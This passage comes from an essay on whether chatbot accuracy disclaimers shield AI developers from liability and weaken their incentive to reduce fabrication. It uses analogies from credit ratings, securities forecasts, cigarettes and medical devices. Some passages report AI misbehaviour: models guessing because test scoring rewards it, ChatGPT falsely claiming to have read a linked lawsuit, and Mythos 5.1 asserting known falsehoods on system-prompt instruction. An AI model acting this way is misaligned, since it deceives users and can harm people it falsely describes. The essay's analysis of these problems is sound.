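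The two ranges overlap almost completely, but this does not show that disclaimers are useless, because the exchanges also differed in symptom, accuracy and tone, and everyone saw them in the same order. The highest figure with a disclaimer came from an answer that told the user heartburn is never dangerous and should be ignored. Three quarters of participants considered that advice inaccurate, so the advice probably made more of them want to see a doctor than the disclaimer did. Participants also reported only whether they intended to seek a second opinion, and people may be more careful on a questionnaire than when they have symptoms.

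Participants spotted some errors without help, but the share who judged false advice accurate ranged from 11% for the heartburn answer to 36% for one that attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration. Although that answer began with "probably", participants tended to think the chatbot sounded confident.

Developers may be using fewer medical disclaimers. Denecke and Gabarron cite studies that found disclaimers in about 70% to 100% of chatbots' health answers, but they also cite recent research that found many commercial chatbots had removed them altogether. The studies may have covered different products or dates. Scott Winters, the pastor suing OpenAI over medical advice, alleges that he saw a similar decline while using ChatGPT.

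Such a decline would be a problem for the incentive argument as well as for patients. A caveat inside an answer about a symptom is more like the reminders that had some effect in experiments, while the line under the chat box is more like the warning that had none. If courts give developers credit for the line, developers lose little legal protection by dropping the caveats, which may annoy users but are more likely to work.

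### Sources and doubts about a particular answer

A user who distrusts every answer equally still needs a way to tell which ones are wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, investigated which features of an answer would help. They first watched 16 people solve problems with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. The participants looked for sources and became suspicious when an explanation contradicted itself.

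The researchers then gave 308 people difficult factual questions and prepared answers attributed to a fictional AI called Theta. Some answers were right and some were wrong, and they came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike. Sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, which a blanket disclaimer cannot do because it applies equally to every answer.

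People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This evidence is less certain because only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. These arose naturally instead of being assigned at random, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. The finding is also awkward for developers, because a model that writes more coherent explanations will make its remaining errors harder to notice.

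Links to sources have their own problems. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment on AI search, participants rarely clicked on the links. Unopened links may only make an answer look more credible. The false AI Overviews in Munich had links too. Real answers also often appeal to authority without any link. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the answers they studied invoked research, experts or reports, but only 1.33% included a written web address, although their records may have lost some links.

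The earlier experiment mainly tested a different approach, in which the AI expressed doubt about a particular answer with words such as "I'm not sure, but". Later researchers cite it as evidence that these words reduce reliance on wrong output. How a developer expresses doubt seems to matter a lot. *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents* (Metzger, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared the influence of an authoritative style with that of disclaimers about a chatbot's limits. Denecke and Gabarron's participants barely noticed the word "probably".

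Showing uncertainty with colour was less successful than expressing it in words. One group in the experiment with logic questions and jars saw GPT-4o's uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. On the logic questions, they followed 38% of the wrong advice, compared with 56% for people who saw no highlighting, but they also seemed to follow less of the right advice (52% compared with 66%). They also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. A word may be uncertain because several phrasings would work equally well, so the highlighting did not necessarily mark the facts most likely to be wrong.

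Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues report that such descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used a general warning with a brief explanation, four sentences saying that models can sound confident, make honest mistakes, or follow instructions to manipulate people. A more specific version added which side the AI had been instructed to argue for. The protection described in the title is against deliberate persuasion, where a warning can name the motive. Fabrication has no such motive, so a useful warning has to identify the weak point in the answer.

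To give a specific warning, a developer has to find a source, estimate the model's chance of error, or learn on which subjects it fails, while a blanket disclaimer requires none of this. Each of these steps also helps to make the answers more accurate. For instance, a system that cannot find a source for an accusation could leave the accusation out.

### Reading the warning after the harm

When a judge reads a warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", the judge already knows which answer was false, so the warning seems to refer to that answer. The user saw the same warning beside hundreds of answers, most of them probably right, with nothing to link it to the false one. A judge can therefore find the warning clear and the user careless even if the warning would have changed hardly anyone's behavior.

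Developers could give courts better evidence than most of these experiments can. A company could hide the warning under the chat box from a few thousand randomly chosen users for a month, then compare how often they and other users opened sources, asked for confirmation or corrected the chatbot. This would miss checks that people made elsewhere, but it would measure how much the warning still affects people who have seen it for years. If a company asks a court to give weight to its warning, the court could reasonably expect the company to know the result of such a test.

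## Whether liability made statements and products more reliable in other industries

Such a test would measure only what users do. Researchers would have to compare developers who face different liability for the same falsehoods to find out whether developers would spend more on accuracy if disclaimers protected them less. Nobody has done this. The closest evidence comes from other industries, where new laws or waves of lawsuits suddenly changed what companies could expect to pay.

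### Credit ratings as opinions

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. For decades they have told investors that a rating is an opinion, not a statement of fact or a recommendation to buy. According to *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015), this defense worked well in American courts. The agencies argued that the constitution protected their opinions as free speech, so investors had to prove actual malice, the standard that Walters faced in Georgia. Few lawsuits reached trial.

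The free speech defence seems to have protected the rating agencies more than their disclaimers did. In 2009 a federal judge in New York let Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and other investors sue Moody's and S&P over notes backed partly by mortgages. She rejected the free speech defence because the agencies had given these ratings only to a select group of investors. She also held that calling a misleading rating an opinion did not excuse it, because people can be liable for opinions they do not genuinely hold or have no basis for. An Australian court went further in 2012 and found S&P liable in negligence, despite its disclaimers, to local councils that had lost over 90% of their money on notes with its top rating. An appeal court upheld that ruling in 2014.

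### Ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

Many people blamed the 2008 financial crisis partly on generous credit ratings, and in July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. Under the Act, investors who sued a rating agency for fraud had to show only that it had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly. The Act also made it easier for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, to punish an agency. These changes correspond to a higher q in the earlier model.

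Dimitrov and colleagues compared 18,606 corporate bond rating announcements from the four and a half years before the Act with 8,019 from the 22 months after it. The agencies had become stricter. For comparable companies, the odds that a bond got a speculative rating (below investment grade) were 1.19 times as high as before. The odds of a "false warning", a speculative rating for a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high.

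That second figure is less alarming than it sounds, because most bonds just below the line are expected to survive the year, so the measure largely reflects how often agencies gave low ratings. The raw share of false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2% because companies' finances were improving, and the increase appears only after adjusting statistically for that improvement.

The reaction of investors is better evidence. If the agencies had started to investigate more carefully, their announcements should have moved prices more.

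| Average price change around a rating change | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds, after a downgrade | −1.02% | −0.65% |
| Shares, after a downgrade | −2.46% | −1.25% |
| Shares, after an upgrade | +0.06% | +0.37% (not a significant change) |

Investors reacted less to downgrades, presumably because they suspected the agencies were protecting themselves. Upgrades moved bond prices about as much as before.

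A hypothetical example shows why more liability could have this result. Suppose an agency cannot tell whether a bond belongs above or below the line. If it rates the bond above the line, there is a 1% chance of a default that would cost it $50 million, so its expected cost is $500,000. If it rates the bond below the line, nobody sues. Research that would settle the question costs $600,000. The agency's cheapest choice is to give the lower rating and skip the research.

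It is hard to be sure that the Act was responsible, because the agencies had just been through a crisis that damaged their reputations. Dimitrov and colleagues found that the agencies also became stricter and gave more false warnings after the 2001 recession, but investors did not react less to downgrades then. After Dodd-Frank, the changes were also largest in industries where Fitch, the third big agency, had a small market share and Moody's and S&P had the most to lose from a damaged reputation. That pattern did not appear after 2001. The Act probably contributed, although the study cannot separate the threat of lawsuits from the threat of punishment by the SEC.

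Another part of the Act made rating agencies liable as experts for ratings that companies included in the official documents for new securities. In response, the agencies refused to let companies include their ratings. The market for securities backed by loans froze, and the SEC suspended its requirement that the documents for those securities include ratings.

The Dodd-Frank Act also harmed some of the companies being rated. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk and Corporate Finance*, found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after the Act than similar companies without ratings. *The Game Changer* (2021) is more favourable, reporting that companies near the investment-grade cutoff became less likely to seek a third rating, typically from Fitch, to get their bonds over it. This improved how borrowers used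 ratings, but it does not show that the ratings became more accurate.

A chatbot developer may respond to liability as the agencies did if the law punishes only one kind of error. Defamation law does this, because a false accusation can lead to a lawsuit but withholding a true one cannot. Liability for medical advice is less one-sided, because a dose that is too low can injure someone as well as one that is too high.

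Liability may work better for chatbots than it did for credit ratings, because chatbots still make many false statements that a developer could prevent. In the study's sample, no investment-grade corporate bond defaulted within a year, before or after the Act, so the agencies could hardly reduce the error that the Act was meant to punish. The study left out complex mortgage securities, whose ratings had failed in the crisis.

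### Company forecasts and meaningful warnings

Dodd-Frank also removed credit ratings from a legal protection that depends on warnings. Congress had created this "safe harbour" in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 because it believed that companies were not publishing forecasts for fear that shareholders who lost money might sue if the forecasts proved wrong.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78u–5*, a company is not liable to private claimants for a forecast if it labels the forecast as one and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could change the result. It is also not liable if the forecast was immaterial, or if the claimant cannot prove that an executive who made or approved it actually knew it was false. Because any one of these is enough, most courts accept that a good warning protects even a forecast the executive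 knew to be false. This is more generous than the protection in the Georgia case, where OpenAI was helped by both its warnings and the care it had taken.

The warning has to be specific, however. In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), a federal appeals court considered forecasts about the company's investments in risky bonds. According to the National Law Review, the court required warnings specific to the company and its forecasts, and the company had to show that its warnings qualified. A "blanket (boilerplate)" disclaimer that investments carry risk was not enough. *New Guidance for Protecting Forward-Looking Statements*, a note by the law firm Dykema, adds that American Express had repeated the same warning in two reports, although the second disclosed a loss of $182 million. The court held that the warning did not qualify, but American Express still won because the shareholders had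 not adequately alleged that anyone knew the forecast was false.

*The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) compared forecasts by 523 computer and drug companies before and after the 1995 Act gave forecasts legal protection. Forecast errors did not change significantly, although they should have grown if the protection encouraged carelessness. Any tendency to be too optimistic did not change significantly either. More of the companies published forecasts after the Act, and they published more on average. The increase was larger for companies at greater risk of a lawsuit, which suggests that the Act caused at least some of it. Companies also gave more detail, such as narrower ranges for expected sales, according to a Stanford press release about an earlier version of the paper (Buell, 1998).

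Rosen argued in *The Statutory Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements After Two and a Half Years* that the safe harbour had "wholly failed" to encourage forecasts. Rosen and three colleagues studied the official filings of more than 60 companies and found little change. Rosen objected that the Stanford study named no companies, so nobody could check it. Both results may be right, because Rosen's sample covered written filings by a wider range of companies, while Johnson and colleagues counted forecasts in industries where lawsuits were a particular worry. Rosen was a lawyer who defended public companies, and wanted Congress to extend their protection to claims under state law.

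Neither study supports the fear that protection would make forecasts worse. But Johnson and colleagues compared only the years around the Act, and finding no significant change does not prove that nothing changed. Knowledge at Wharton describes a later study by Jonathan Rogers and Phillip Stocken, covering 600 companies between 1996 and 2000, which concluded that investors knew they could not take managers' forecasts at face value. That study included no forecasts from before the Act, so it cannot show whether the Act made them less trustworthy.

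Requiring specific warnings seems to have improved them. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007) found that companies at greater risk of a lawsuit included more cautionary language, updated it more from year to year, and made it easier to read. They did not remove it when the risk fell. HKUST (2022) reports that a later rule requiring companies to disclose their main risks made those that had not done so before more willing to make forward-looking statements in words. These findings suggest that courts could get chatbot developers to write better warnings by giving no weight to blanket ones, but they don't show whether the chatbots' answers would improve too.

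The safe harbour for forecasts looks less risky than a similar rule for chatbot answers would be. A careful forecast can still turn out wrong, so protecting it makes sense. Everyone also learns within months whether it was right, and an executive who is often wrong loses credibility with investors, whereas a person whom a chatbot falsely accuses may never hear about it. Most importantly, the safe harbour does not cover false statements about the present or the past. When the airline ValuJet tried to use it, a court in Georgia refused to dismiss the claims because the shareholders were complaining about existing facts, including what approval the airline needed to expand. Walters, Starbuck and Wolf River also complained almost entirely about statements of existing fact.

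### Cigarette warnings

Companies write their own warnings about forecasts, but Congress wrote the one that American cigarette packets have had to carry since 1966. A 1969 law strengthened the wording and barred the states from imposing any other "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of correctly labeled cigarettes.

Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her family continued her lawsuit against Liggett and two other manufacturers, and in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992) the US Supreme Court decided how much of it federal cigarette-labelling law blocked. The main opinion held that the family could not claim that the companies' advertising after 1969 should have included more or clearer warnings, or that it had neutralised the official warning by making smoking look attractive. But the 1969 labelling law did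 not block claims that a company had broken an express promise, lied about a fact or conspired to hide one, or claims about its testing and research.

The label therefore protected the companies against one kind of claim, even from smokers whom a better warning might have persuaded to quit. After 1969, manufacturers that met the federal requirement still had a legal reason not to lie, but they had little legal reason to warn people more clearly.

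Users' knowledge of a risk can also matter without any such law. The jury in *Cipollone* found that Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966, when the packets had no warning. But it held Cipollone 80% responsible for her illness, so under New Jersey law that claim won her family nothing. Developers could make a similar argument about users who have seen the disclaimer under the chat box for years. It would be less convincing because these users don't know which answers are false, whereas smokers know which product carries the risk.

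The ruling does not mean that a chatbot disclaimer blocks claims in the same way, because OpenAI chose its own warning and a company cannot override state law by printing one. Cigarettes are also weak evidence on whether protection from liability makes products worse. Manufacturers changed their products, notably by selling filtered and "light" cigarettes, but the US National Cancer Institute concluded in 2001 that decades of lower-tar designs had not reduced the harm to public health. Perhaps no amount of liability could have produced a safe cigarette, whereas developers have already made chatbots more accurate.

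### Lawsuits over medical devices

In 2008 the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* gave some makers of medical devices broader protection than cigarette companies had. It blocked most state-law claims over designs that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review. That protection at least depended on an outside review of the product's safety, which nobody conducts when a developer adds a disclaimer.

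*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) studied 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Lawsuits against devices with the strictest review became less common after *Riegel* than lawsuits against other high-risk devices. The main finding is that companies that were sued became about 40% less likely to submit a new product of the same type to the FDA while the litigation lasted, which was about seven years on average. Submissions recovered afterwards, and the companies did not cut back on other types of product or file fewer patents.

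The devices that companies introduced during and after the litigation also seemed safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported with them, and the companies filed more safety-related patents while the lawsuits were active. Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so they could not calculate the risk per patient. Doctors may also have avoided using the new devices on their sickest patients. The evidence that lawsuits improved safety is encouraging but not conclusive.

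One likely reason for the delay is that a lawyer can present a safer design as evidence that the old one was defective. Henderson and colleagues worried that developers who keep correcting their models might create evidence against themselves in the same way.

Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let companies report problems with about 100 types of device to a database hidden from the public. The study also found that more public reports made a lawsuit more likely, but additional hidden reports made no difference. Most false chatbot answers are also hidden from the public, so they put little legal pressure on developers however courts treat disclaimers.

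### Scanners and implants

Publicity can make products safer even when the law stays the same. In October 2009 a Los Angeles medical centre disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found that after extensive media coverage, patents for technology that controls or reduces radiation more than doubled relative to other patents for the same kinds of equipment. Companies also introduced more new products. Hospitals used high-radiation scans less but became more likely to replace their scanners, which suggests that they were willing to pay for safer equipment.

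The hospital had caused the overdoses by using the wrong settings. The manufacturers could have blamed the hospital, much as a developer can blame a user who did not check an answer, but they added alerts that made the mistake harder to repeat. Some also adopted a way of constructing images that needed much less radiation but was slower and gave poorer pictures. This is good evidence for Polinsky and Shavell's argument that customers can push companies towards safety. It is weaker evidence about the effect of liability, because the law had not changed, although hospitals may have wanted safer scanners partly to avoid being sued themselves. Hospitals also have the expertise to compare radiation doses, whereas few chatbot users can compare how often two products give made-up answers.

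Liability had a very different effect on implants. In the 1980s, Vitek made jaw implants from a material that DuPont supplied. Galasso and Luo (2019) report in *When does product liability risk chill innovation* that each implant contained about five cents' worth of the material. Many of the implants fell apart, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had far more money.

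Since the 1950s, DuPont had told manufacturers in a disclaimer that it did not make its materials for medical use and that they had to rely on their own medical judgment. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million. A disclaimer that succeeds in court can therefore still leave a company with large legal bills.

After lawsuits over jaw and breast implants, DuPont stopped supplying materials for permanent implants, and other suppliers followed. Galasso and Luo excluded those two types and still found that implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. DuPont's innovation in materials did not decline, because implants were a tiny part of its business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making an implant, and implant patents recovered four or five years later.

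Galasso and Luo think that something similar could happen in AI, where a large company may supply many small businesses that would go bankrupt if they had to pay for serious harm. A developer might then refuse to supply its model to a start-up that gives medical advice, even if the advice would be useful. But a developer has more control over the final product than DuPont had over the design of Vitek's jaw implant, because it trains the model that writes the answers. It can often make those answers more accurate even when another company sells the product under its own name.

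Liability seems to have made some products safer but not others, partly because companies had different ways to respond to it. The device manufacturers could improve the products that people sued them over. DuPont could not redesign Vitek's implant, so it left the market. The rating agencies could have investigated more, but found it cheaper to issue pessimistic ratings. An AI developer could respond in any of these ways, so the effect of removing a disclaimer's protection would depend on whether courts also penalized withholding correct answers, and on whether customers would tolerate a chatbot that often declined to answer.

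## What moves AI developers to reduce false output

AI developers' models make fewer false statements than they did in early 2025, although the developers still use accuracy disclaimers. This is some of the improvement that liability is supposed to bring about. It is hard to tell whether developers were trying to avoid lawsuits or increase sales, because a model that makes things up less often helps with both.

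### Error rates since 2025

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model made incorrect claims 9.6% of the time, compared with 12.9% for the older GPT-4o, according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025). In December it released GPT-5.2 and reported further improvement. The table below compares the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before answering. Its first row comes from *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that repeats figures Mashable found in OpenAI's documentation. The other rows come from Aigazine's account of the system card, the technical report a developer publishes with a model.

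| Measure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hallucination rate | 16.8% | 12.7% | 10.9% |
| Answers with at least one major error | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| Individual claims that were incorrect | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The error rate of GPT-5 Thinking was 1.1%, 7.3% or 16.8%, depending on the measure. Part of the gap arises because an answer that makes ten claims, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, has almost a 10% chance of containing an error. Web access also matters, since GPT-5.2 hallucinated less when it could browse. GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5 on one measure and worse on the other two, so progress was not steady. When measures disagree like this, a company that can choose which number to advertise will usually have a favorable one.

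OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, a new default model for ChatGPT, made 52.5% fewer fabricated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult questions about medicine, law and finance. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, which collects evidence on companies' claims, notes that OpenAI used its own questions and that such results depend heavily on the choice of questions. Users also can't tell from a percentage reduction how many errors are left.

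OpenAI reported a smaller reduction in inaccurate claims, 37.3%, on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. This is some evidence that user complaints feed into OpenAI's work on accuracy, though users can flag only the errors they notice.

Outsiders have trouble checking these numbers. The day after OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Fortune (2026) quoted two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who said the card did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run its tests. OpenAI also wrote in its announcement that the scores were "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result at any setting for how long the model reasons. If that applies to factual accuracy too, someone who uses a faster setting may get more errors than the published score suggests.

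### Knowing more and guessing more

The research firm Artificial Analysis runs an independent test, AA-Omniscience, that separates two measures a single error rate combines. Its accuracy score is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Its non-hallucination rate reflects how often a model that lacks the answer declines or says so, instead of giving a wrong one. An overall index balances the two. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on Anthropic's 2026 models, Claude Fable 5 came first on accuracy and on the index, but only 15th on the non-hallucination rate.

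One model can rank both first and fifteenth. Suppose, for example, that two models are each asked 100 questions, and the index subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Index | Wrong answers when it did not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| Model D | 35 | 13 | 52 | 22 | 20% |

Model C scores higher on the index than Model D because it gives far more correct answers, but it also gives more than twice as many false ones. A programmer who can test each answer would probably prefer Model C. Model D is better for someone who could be falsely accused, because that person loses nothing when it declines to answer more often.

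A newer model can decline to answer less often than its predecessor. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial guide to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model outperformed every earlier Claude on nearly every measure of honesty. The card distinguished inventing facts about the world from inventing things about material a user has supplied. ChatGPT did the latter when it claimed to have read the lawsuit that Riehl linked. But in a later card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Anthropic evidently did not require a new model to give fewer false answers before releasing it.

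### Progress while the disclaimers stayed

The disclaimers hardly changed during this period. Anthropic's older terms required business customers to warn their own users not to rely on factual statements "without independently checking their accuracy", and its current terms still do. If those customers keep to their contracts, people who use Claude through another company's product should see some warning, which narrows one gap in the notices.

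Disclaimers clearly don't stop developers from improving their models, so developers will do some work on accuracy even if courts don't force them to. But this doesn't show how much faster the models would have improved if disclaimers had protected developers less, because better techniques can reduce errors even while the incentive weakens.

In the earlier model of the developer's choice, a developer that expected to pay for 25% of the harm spent $4 million on accuracy and left 200 falsehoods. Now suppose that better techniques make each dollar four times as effective, so that spending e million dollars leaves 1000/(1+4e) falsehoods instead of 1000/(1+e). If the developer still expected to pay for 25% of the harm, it would spend $2.25 million and leave 100 falsehoods. But if courts started to accept its disclaimer at the same time, and its share fell to 16%, it would spend $1.75 million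 and leave 125.

The disclaimer was responsible for 25 of the 125 remaining falsehoods, but an outsider would see only that the total had dropped from 200 and might conclude that the disclaimer had done no harm. To measure such an effect in the real world, a researcher would need developers with similar technology but different legal protection. The large developers sell much the same models in Georgia and in Germany, so a researcher would learn little about how they train them even by comparing countries.

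### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that fabrication persists because developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. They compare the models to students guessing on a hard exam. This is one of the best explanations of the problem, and it has little to do with the law.

Kalai and colleagues begin their argument with the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. A model that produced only true statements could also be used to sort true statements from false ones. If the text contains too little information for this sorting, the model cannot avoid producing some false statements. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but it cannot work out from ordinary text the birthday of someone hardly anybody has written about. They conclude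 that statistical pressure is enough to explain these errors, without anything mysterious about language models.

That does not explain why the errors survive later training, when developers could teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame the tests. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It reliably answers 60 correctly, and its guess on each of the other 40 has a 25% chance of being right. If it always guesses, it gets an average of 70 right and 30 wrong. If it declines to answer those 40, it gets 60 right and none wrong.

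Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The guesser then scores 70 and the honest model 60, so a developer who trains for high scores will end up with the guesser. If each wrong answer cost a point, the guesser would score 40 and the honest model would win easily. In this example any penalty above a third of a point is enough. More generally, if a guess has probability p of being right and a wrong answer costs k points, guessing gains

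p − k(1−p)

on average, which is positive only when p is greater than k/(1+k). With no penalty, even a one-in-a-thousand guess is worth making.

Kalai and colleagues think adding a few special tests for hallucination will not solve the problem, because developers will keep training for the well-known tests that dominate public rankings. They want the people who run those tests to change the scoring. AA-Omniscience already scores declining to answer above answering wrongly, but Claude Fable 5 still ranked first overall with a mediocre non-hallucination rate. Penalizing wrong answers reduces the advantage of guessing without making the most cautious model the winner.

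Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and a developer benefits from blaming tests that the whole industry uses. But OpenAI is free to penalise wrong answers when it trains its own models. The paper could also help people who sue developers. If models guess partly because of how developers train and score them, some fabrications result from a choice, and a claimant could point to a different scoring rule as the reasonable alternative design that American courts often ask for.

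Liability can serve as the missing penalty for false answers. Suppose a correct answer about a stranger is worth 10 cents to a developer, while a false one does $10 of harm on average, and the developer expects to pay 4% of that, or 40 cents. The developer then gains from letting the model answer only if the answer is more than 80% likely to be right. If a disclaimer halves the developer's share of the harm, the threshold falls to about 67%. If the disclaimer removes liability altogether, the developer gains from an answer however unlikely it is to be true, unless wrong guesses drive away customers or lower the model's test scores. A disclaimer therefore does more damage when guessing also raises test scores.

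### What business customers want

Businesses that use AI seem to care a lot about fabrication. In a survey of 820 decision-makers in the first half of 2026, cited in Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, 55% of organisations named reliability and the management of hallucinations as a top challenge in adopting generative AI. This figure warrants some caution because respondents could evidently name more than one challenge (53% pointed to privacy and security), and because Futurum ran the survey itself and sells advice to the technology industry. Even so, a developer that wants these organisations as customers has a good reason to reduce errors, whether or not a court accepts its disclaimer.

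Some of this commercial pressure probably starts as legal pressure on the customer. Courts punish lawyers who file invented citations, so a law firm will want a tool that does not invent them. Air Canada had to compensate Moffatt for false information from its chatbot. A deployer held responsible for false output may demand better answers from its supplier, or change suppliers, even if the supplier's contract excludes all liability for errors. But a disclaimer that protected the deployer from its own customers' claims would remove this incentive.

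Anthropic launched a version of Claude for financial advisers in September 2026, with the broker Charles Schwab among its early partners. Anthropic stresses that a human must still review and approve investment recommendations and messages to clients (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). This review is much more useful than a disclaimer under a chat box, because advisers are professionals who know the answers need checking and have duties to their clients. But it also leaves advisers with the work of checking and the blame for errors. How hard they push Anthropic to improve Claude will depend on how many errors they catch and how long the checking takes.

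Customers do not always want the truth, either. A business that builds a product on Claude writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions for every conversation. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow a system prompt that told it to assert something it knew to be false, if it judged the falsehood to be fairly harmless. This differs from fabrication because the falsehood is deliberate, but it still misleads the reader, and the paying customer has no reason to complain.

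### What developers tell investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in which it had to describe its legal risks to investors. American companies must submit this form before they first sell shares to the public. According to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), 93 of the filing's 335 pages list risks, one of which is the spread of dangerous misinformation.

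Almazora reports that Anthropic warned its models' output could lead to claims for product liability, negligence, breach of consumer protection law and failure to warn. Anthropic also said it was an open question whether AI systems are products or services. The court in Hangzhou had to decide that question before it could dismiss Liang's claim. The same month, the Federal Trade Commission had sent Anthropic a compulsory request for material on subjects including consumer protection and product safety.

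Anthropic tells users to confirm every answer independently, but it has also warned investors about legal claims over output, particularly claims for failure to warn. Its lawyers would have had less reason to include that warning if they thought the disclaimer protected the company from such claims. In the model's terms, Anthropic seems to believe that its share of the harm is above zero despite the disclaimer.

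The filing is weaker evidence of what Anthropic worries about. Shareholders can sue over a risk that a company failed to mention, and the statutory protection for forecasts does not cover a company's first public share sale, so lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. A company can also disclose a risk without reducing it. SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok, warned in its own 2026 filing that two of the chatbot's modes, "Spicy" and "Unhinged", could produce "misinformation or deceptive outputs", Gizmodo reported. SpaceX said it designed such modes to be more candid or irreverent, according to PC Gamer. The company was selling the feature while warning investors about it, so the risk factor served as a blanket disclaimer for shareholders.

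Anthropic was more specific about the limits of its contracts. Before the filing became public, Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reported the company's warning that its caps on liability might not be "enforceable or adequate". The warning concerned AI agents, which can delete a customer's data or move money without anybody approving each step. The caps may work better against claims over false statements, which are a different kind of harm, but they still cannot bind someone who never signed the contract.

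As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a formal duty to consider people other than its shareholders. It states in the filing that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of "those materially affected" by its conduct. Someone whom Claude falsely accuses of a crime would seem to be materially affected. But under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, so its effect depends mostly on what the directors choose to do.

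### Insurance

Insurance could strengthen or weaken a developer's incentive to reduce false statements, depending on its terms. If an insurer covers every false statement for the same premium, however many there are, the developer has little financial reason to avoid them. If the premium rises with the error rate, the developer pays for its errors even before anyone brings a claim. If no insurer will cover false statements, the developer bears the full cost of any claim it loses.

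Anthropic's limited disclosures suggest that it bears much of its own risk. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that its insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that it has given some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. Technology companies often give such indemnities for copyright claims, and nothing suggests that Anthropic has promised to cover losses from false answers.

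*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's bleakest passage on insurance, which is about catastrophes so large that the whole industry might be unable to pay. The passage doesn't apply to losses from a wrong drug dose or an invented lawsuit, which are the kind insurers routinely handle.

For those smaller losses, the pressure falls first on deployers. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A clinic whose insurer adopts one would have to pay if its chatbot harmed a patient, so it would have more reason to choose a reliable model or go without a chatbot. A few insurers instead sell cover for AI errors. To set a price, they need to estimate how often a system is wrong, and a notice that it can make mistakes doesn't help them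 do that.

### Responses to particular complaints

Developers' motives are easier to see when somebody complains about a particular falsehood, because the developer responds soon afterward. The developer can make the model give a better answer, block the answer, or change who has access to the model. These responses take different amounts of money and work, and only a better answer gives the user true information.

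ChatGPT's disclaimer did not remove all the legal pressure on OpenAI. When Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue, the company responded with a filter that blocked ChatGPT's answers about him, which did not make the model itself more truthful.

Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot, Meta AI, said he had taken part in the Capitol riot. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, publicly apologised that month and conceded that an earlier fix had not dealt with the underlying problem. The two sides settled in August, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI. They announced that Meta had made great progress on accuracy but gave no figures. Political bias is also a different problem from fabrication, since a model with no political leaning could still invent a criminal record for someone.

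Meta settled before any court ruled on its warnings, so we can't know whether they would have protected it. It may have settled because it feared losing, or because it would rather offer an adviser's role and an undisclosed sum than fight a long, embarrassing case against a man with a large audience.

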